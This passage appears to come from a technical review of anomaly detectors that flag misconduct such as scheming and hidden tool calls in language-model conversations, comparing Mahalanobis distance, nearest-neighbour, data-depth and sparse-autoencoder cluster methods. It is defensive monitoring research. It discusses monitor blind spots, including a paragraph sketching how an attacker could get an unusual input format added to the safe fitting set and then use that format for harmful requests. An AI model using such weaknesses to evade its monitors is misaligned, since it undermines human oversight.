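To allow for this similarity, Feng and colleagues also trained six guards for each held-out kind of misconduct, each with only one of the other kinds added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Together, the six did about as well as the single broadly trained guard on most kinds, but clearly worse on scheming and hidden tool calls. They conclude that diverse training data does not reliably help guards catch new kinds of misconduct.

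However, the comparison favours the six guards. Each has its own threshold with a 1% false positive rate, so together they can flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. At an equal false positive rate, the benefit of training one guard on diverse data would probably look larger. Feng and colleagues also did not report results for the broadly trained guards with the distance added, so it is unclear how much of the detector's benefit would remain.

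### Harmless novelty

MOOD also includes the 500 harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated into Swahili. The guard with the distance wrongly flagged 98.4% of them. With perplexity instead of the distance, the guard flagged 10.9% and kept most of the improvement in recall (a published average of 43.1%).

Swahili jokes therefore received higher scores than nearly all the examples of insecure code. Either the jokes' hidden states were further from the fitting set, or the guard was less confident that the jokes were safe.

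Feng and colleagues reply that a developer can check unfamiliar but harmless inputs and add them to the fitting set. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the share flagged to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%.

So few examples can have such a large effect because of masking, as with massive activations. Suppose that Swahili conversations share a shift that adds s to D². If a share q of the fitting set now has the same shift, the variance along that direction grows, and the shift adds only about

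s / (1 + qs).

If 20 of the 40,000 conversations in the fitting set are in Swahili, q is 0.0005. A shift that would add 10,000 to D² without those conversations in the set then adds about 1,700.

The same calculation applies to harmful conversations in Swahili. After the update, the language no longer raises their distance much, so detection depends mainly on a guard trained on English. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged average recall does not measure this loss. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a benchmark suitable for testing it, published in July 2026, of attempts to make models misbehave in Swahili and seven other African languages.

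The remedy also requires someone to find each new kind of harmless input first. Feng and colleagues knew that the conversations in this experiment were in Swahili and that all of them were safe. In deployment, a developer learns of a new kind of input through its false alarms, which are mixed in with all the other alarms, and needs a reviewer who can read the language. New kinds of harmless input are as hard to foresee as misconduct and probably far more common. A developer can add foreseeable languages in advance, but not a file format or prompting trend that doesn't exist yet.

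An attacker could also exploit the updates by sending many harmless conversations in an unusual format, waiting for the developer to add that format to the fitting set, and then using it for harmful requests.

Lowering the guard's threshold improves average recall about as much as adding the distance does. The guard alone had a published average recall of 44.1% at a 2% false positive rate, compared with 44.8% at 1% when combined with the distance. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the false alarms on familiar conversations, adding 10,000 a day for a service with a million such conversations a day. Adding the distance avoids those extra alarms but flags nearly every conversation as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. If more than about 1% of harmless traffic is that unfamiliar, lowering the threshold gives similar average recall with fewer false alarms, unless it also makes the guard flag many unfamiliar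 conversations.

A score that compares two distances could reduce false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fits one Gaussian to each of several harmless and malicious datasets, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus its distance to the nearest malicious one. A Swahili joke at a distance of 80 from both gets a score of 0 and might raise no alarm. But unforeseen misconduct could also be about equally far from both, and the score would then miss it.

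### Domain shift in hallucination scores

Language is only one of the harmless differences that can swamp a signal. Changes of subject can do the same, as Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found for scores that are meant to detect false answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ready-made answers, some correct and some wrong, to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word is repeated. Then they computed three scores from the model's internal values. The hidden score is

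(1/m) log det(HHᵀ),

where the rows of H are the hidden states of the text's m tokens. It is larger when the hidden states are long and point in many different directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the tokens' hidden states spread across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

For the largest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication and 0.69 on history. When Yeats and colleagues mixed all three subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.57. The scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all three.

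Their remedy compares each answer with altered versions of itself. If f is the score of the original answer, and the altered versions have scores with mean m_f and standard deviation s_f, the normalised score is

f* = (f − m_f) / s_f.

In slides on the study, Yeats and colleagues use the example "What is 4 × 3?", with 12 as the answer and 13, 9 and 15 as the altered answers. A correct answer should score lower than its altered versions, but a wrong answer such as 11 should not. Because the question stays the same, its effect on the score largely cancels out.

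For the smallest errors on the mixed subjects, this raised the attention score's AUROC by 34 points, to 0.89. The hidden score and matrix entropy gained about 40 points each and reached 0.96. These figures are for each score's best layer, which Yeats and colleagues chose using labelled answers.

The test was also easier than many real cases. Yeats and colleagues altered each answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, and the smallest errors in the counting questions were always 1, so the altered versions of a wrong count always included the correct answer. A monitor would seldom have the correct answer among its comparisons if the model's error were large or the answer were not a number.

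The method also requires six extra passes through the model and a way to locate the part of the answer to alter, and neither is straightforward for the conversations in MOOD. A misconduct monitor could instead compare a reply with several other replies to the same prompt. For a Swahili prompt, the alternatives would normally also be in Swahili, so the language would no longer make the reply stand out. This would take much more computation than a single Mahalanobis distance, and it would fail if the alternatives contained the same misconduct.

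## One Gaussian against local clusters on six language models

Feng and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to safe conversations of every kind. These conversations probably form clusters, since a maths solution, a Python function and a polite refusal have little in common. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Gaussian with detectors that use many clusters, all fitted only to safe inputs, on six language models. Using clusters helped a lot on one model and much less on most of the others.

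### Two clusters and the gap between them

Suppose normal inputs form two equally common clusters along one direction, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Overall, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 25 = 26, so the standard deviation is 5.1.

| Point | Normal inputs nearby | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0 | 5 |
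| 5 | Many | 0.98 | 0 |
| 8 | Very few | 1.57 | 3 |

As in the earlier two-dimensional example, Mahalanobis distance gives the empty midpoint the lowest possible anomaly score.

With 4,096 coordinates, a gap along one direction matters less. Even measuring it correctly would add only 5² = 25 to a squared distance that varies by about 90 among normal inputs. The bigger problem is that a single covariance mixes clusters that vary in different directions. Suppose there are 2,000 coordinates and 100 equally common clusters with the same centre. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in 20 coordinates of its own and 0.01 in all the others. Every coordinate has a variance of about 0.0101 over the whole fitting set.

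Shifting an input by 0.5 in a coordinate that hardly varies within its cluster moves it by 50 of the cluster's standard deviations. This adds 2,500 to the squared distance based on the cluster's own covariance. With the pooled covariance it adds only 25, while the squared distances of normal inputs vary by about 630. The pooled distribution isn't elliptical, so a better threshold can't separate the anomaly from normal inputs.

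### Nearest neighbours and data depth

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) had already tried a score that does not assume a Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, they divided each vector by its length and used the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the fitting set as the anomaly score. Like the local outlier factor, this score is large in the gap between two clusters. The method assumes only that anomalies lie where normal inputs are sparse and that straight-line distance is a sensible measure of sparsity.

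On an ImageNet classifier, with a threshold that passed 95% of normal photographs, the nearest-neighbour score missed 54.7% of anomalies and Mahalanobis distance missed 87.4%. When Sun and colleagues trained the network to place images of the same class close together, these rates fell to 38.5% and 63.2%. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, however, Mahalanobis distance missed 9.2% of images of house numbers, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours.

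Sun and colleagues blame the Gaussian assumption, which the Henze–Zirkler test rejected for every class. That is weak evidence, since *QAEncoder* found that this test tends to reject even artificial Gaussian data when there are few samples per dimension. The nearest-neighbour score missed nearly all the anomalies on ImageNet without dividing each vector by its length. Müller and Hein found that the same division usually improves Mahalanobis distance, so it may explain part of the nearest-neighbour score's advantage over plain Mahalanobis distance.

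The main drawback is storage. A fitting set of 165,000 vectors with 4,096 coordinates each contains 676 million numbers, while a covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. But a small sample can be enough. Keeping only 1% of the ImageNet training images raised the share of anomalies missed from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the search added almost nothing to the network's running time.

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, similarly limited computation by searching at most 50,000 training images. They averaged the distances to the 25 nearest neighbours and set a separate threshold for each class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

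*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score and sets the threshold from distances within the fitting set. Doing this with Mahalanobis distance would set the threshold too low, because the covariance is overfitted to the same vectors. The nearest-neighbour score has no covariance to fit, so the bias should be small if each vector is left out of its own search and the network did not train on these inputs.

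Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, used data depth, which measures how central a point is. They projected the fitting set onto many random directions u and computed

depth(x) = average over u of min( F_u(x), 1 − F_u(x) ),

where F_u(x) is the share of fitting vectors whose projection onto u is no larger than that of x. The depth is close to 0.5 at the centre of the data and close to 0 far outside, so a low depth indicates an anomaly. It depends on ranks, so a few extreme vectors in the fitting set have little influence. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, whereas the time to invert a covariance matrix grows with its cube.

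Colombo and colleagues tested data depth on text classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and reported an AUROC more than three points higher than that of earlier methods. They also averaged the hidden states over all layers, which may explain part of the gain. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) later compared data depth, Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity layer by layer, and the last layer was rarely the best.

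Depth does not assume a Gaussian distribution, but points in the gap between clusters still score as normal. In the two-cluster example, half of the normal inputs lie on each side of the midpoint, so its depth is 0.5, the highest possible value. The centre of either cluster has a depth of only 0.25. Colombo and colleagues measured depth within the predicted class, which works if each class forms one cluster. A general-purpose assistant has no such classes, so a detector has to find the clusters itself.

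### Sparse features and two cluster-based detectors

Chen and colleagues looked for clusters in the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that converts a hidden state x into a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = max(0, W x + b),

x̂ = V z + c.

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features and λ controls how strongly the penalty pushes them towards zero. The idea is that a language model represents more concepts than its hidden state has coordinates, so the concepts overlap there, and the autoencoder may separate them. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on safe inputs. On Llama 3 8B, an average of 66 features were active (non-zero) per input.

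Their simpler detector, the frequency mask, has four steps.

1. It converts every safe hidden state into features and groups the results into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
2. It finds the features that are active most often over the whole safe set and keeps between 25 and 400 of them, depending on the model.
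3. For a new input, it finds the nearest cluster centre using all the features.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the input and that centre over the kept features. This sum is the anomaly score.

The learned mask also starts from clusters, but for each one it keeps only the features that best reconstruct that cluster's hidden states. On four of the six models, Chen and colleagues then adjusted the autoencoder slightly for each cluster. The score is the reconstruction residual ‖x − x̂‖, computed with the version for the nearest cluster. It resembles a PCA residual with a different subspace for each cluster.

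### Results on six models

The detectors read the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, in a middle or late layer. The safe set had about 206,000 examples, including maths, code, general instructions and refusals of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors on 80% of them and used the rest as normal test inputs. The anomalous test inputs were requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. None of these attacks targeted the detectors, and Chen and colleagues do not claim the detectors are robust to inputs optimised to lower the anomaly score.

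The table gives AUROC, followed by recall at a 5% false positive rate, both averaged over the three kinds of anomaly. The mixture consists of 10 to 100 Gaussians with diagonal covariances, fitted directly to the hidden states without an autoencoder. The probe was trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Mixture of Gaussians | Frequency mask | Learned mask | Supervised probe |
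|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 / 26.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.982 / 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
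| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.983 / 94.2% |

Both masks clearly beat Mahalanobis distance on GPT-oss 20B, by 0.057 and 0.076. The frequency mask gained at most 0.024 on the other models and did clearly worse than the plain distance on Gemma 4 26B. The learned mask gained 0.038 on Qwen2 1.5B and was within 0.004 of Mahalanobis distance on the remaining four models.

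On Ministral 8B, the learned mask barely raised AUROC but raised recall from 45.8% to 68.5%. Across the six models, its recall averaged 57%, compared with 44% for Mahalanobis distance. The frequency mask also averaged 44%, so its small advantage in AUROC did not raise average recall.

The mixture of Gaussians had an average recall of 56%, about as good as the learned mask. Much of the benefit may therefore come from allowing several clusters, and less from the sparse features.

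Chen and colleagues also tested a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe inputs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.756 to 0.886, but it had the highest recall of any unsupervised method on Ministral, 69.4%. Deep SVDD (AUROC 0.389 to 0.665) and CVDD (0.545 to 0.712) did much worse. Both train a network to place safe inputs close to one or several points, but nothing in the training stops the network from placing unsafe inputs there too.

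The supervised probe detected far more misconduct than any detector fitted only to safe inputs, so the hidden states contained much information that those detectors did not use. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of the kinds of misconduct in the test, so its results don't show how well it would detect a new kind.

### Which data entered the Mahalanobis covariance

The comparison is fair to Mahalanobis distance only if its covariance came from safe inputs. Chen and colleagues write that they estimated the mean on safe samples but accumulated the covariance on "the full training pool". If that pool included unsafe inputs, masking would have made the distances of unsafe inputs too small.

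This is probably loose wording. Elsewhere, the paper describes fitting a single Gaussian to the safe training set and using the unsafe examples only for evaluation. Chen and colleagues have published their code, which should settle the question. Any contamination would have put Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage, so the true gain from clusters would probably be smaller than reported.

A shortage of data probably did not limit the Mahalanobis distance's performance. The fitting set had about 165,000 vectors, or about 40 per coordinate for the models with 4,096 coordinates. At that ratio, estimation error raises the average squared distance of new Gaussian inputs by only about 2.5%.

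### Settings chosen with unsafe examples

Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors to safe inputs but chose the settings by AUROC, which also requires unsafe inputs. This matters much more for the masks than for Mahalanobis distance, whose only important setting was the strength of regularisation.

On Ministral 8B, the frequency mask reached an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters. With 10, 25, 100, 200 or 500 clusters, it scored between 0.767 and 0.879, below the 0.892 that Mahalanobis distance reached. On Qwen3 8B, keeping 50 features instead of 200 reduced the mask's AUROC from 0.915 to 0.378.

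The learned mask has the same problem. Adjusting the autoencoder for each cluster improved AUROC on four models but reduced it on GPT-oss from 0.919 to 0.818, below Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues skipped this step on the two models where it hurt performance, but a developer without unsafe examples would not know when to skip it.

The learned mask may also have benefited from how the autoencoders were trained. Chen and colleagues report training them on about 206,000 safe vectors, the size of the whole safe set, so the training data seems to have included the normal test inputs. This could make those inputs easier to reconstruct than new ones.

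Chen and colleagues argue that a successful detector has to exploit local sparsity, meaning that inputs in the same neighbourhood share a small set of active features. The evidence for this is mixed. Their frequency mask keeps the same features for every cluster, and average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790 when the most frequent features were chosen separately for each cluster. Keeping only some of the features did help on GPT-oss and Gemma, where using all of them reduced AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090. On the other models, using all of them changed AUROC by at most 0.014.

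### Unfamiliar harmless inputs and labelled examples

The detectors had trouble with harmless inputs unlike those in the fitting set, as Feng and colleagues' detector did with Swahili. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the normal test inputs, the frequency mask's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless inputs, the mask flagged 12% to 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

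Chen and colleagues corrected this with labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. For each cluster c, they replaced the score s with

a_c s + b_c,

choosing a_c and b_c by logistic regression on the labelled examples. Clusters with few labels stayed close to a single fit for all clusters. AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986 for the frequency mask and between 0.976 and 0.990 for the learned mask. The frequency mask then flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs.

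The correction works because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs fall in different clusters. Depending on the model, half of the unsafe inputs fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless inputs fell in one to three others. The regression can therefore raise the scores of some clusters and lower those of others.

However, 1% of the unsafe inputs is about 3,100 examples, all of the same kinds as those in the test. With only about ten labelled unsafe examples, the frequency mask's AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892. The corrected detector is also now partly a classifier for known misconduct, so a new kind of misconduct will be harder to detect than before if it falls into a cluster whose scores the regression has lowered.

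Separate thresholds for each cluster, like those Roschewitz and Glocker set for each class, could be set using only safe examples. On Llama 3 8B, the frequency mask's single threshold was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, and below the median safe score in seven others. Its false alarms therefore came mostly from a few clusters. Separate thresholds would spread the false alarms more evenly and make the detector more sensitive in the 71 clusters where it had raised none, but they would not stop it from flagging unfamiliar harmless inputs.
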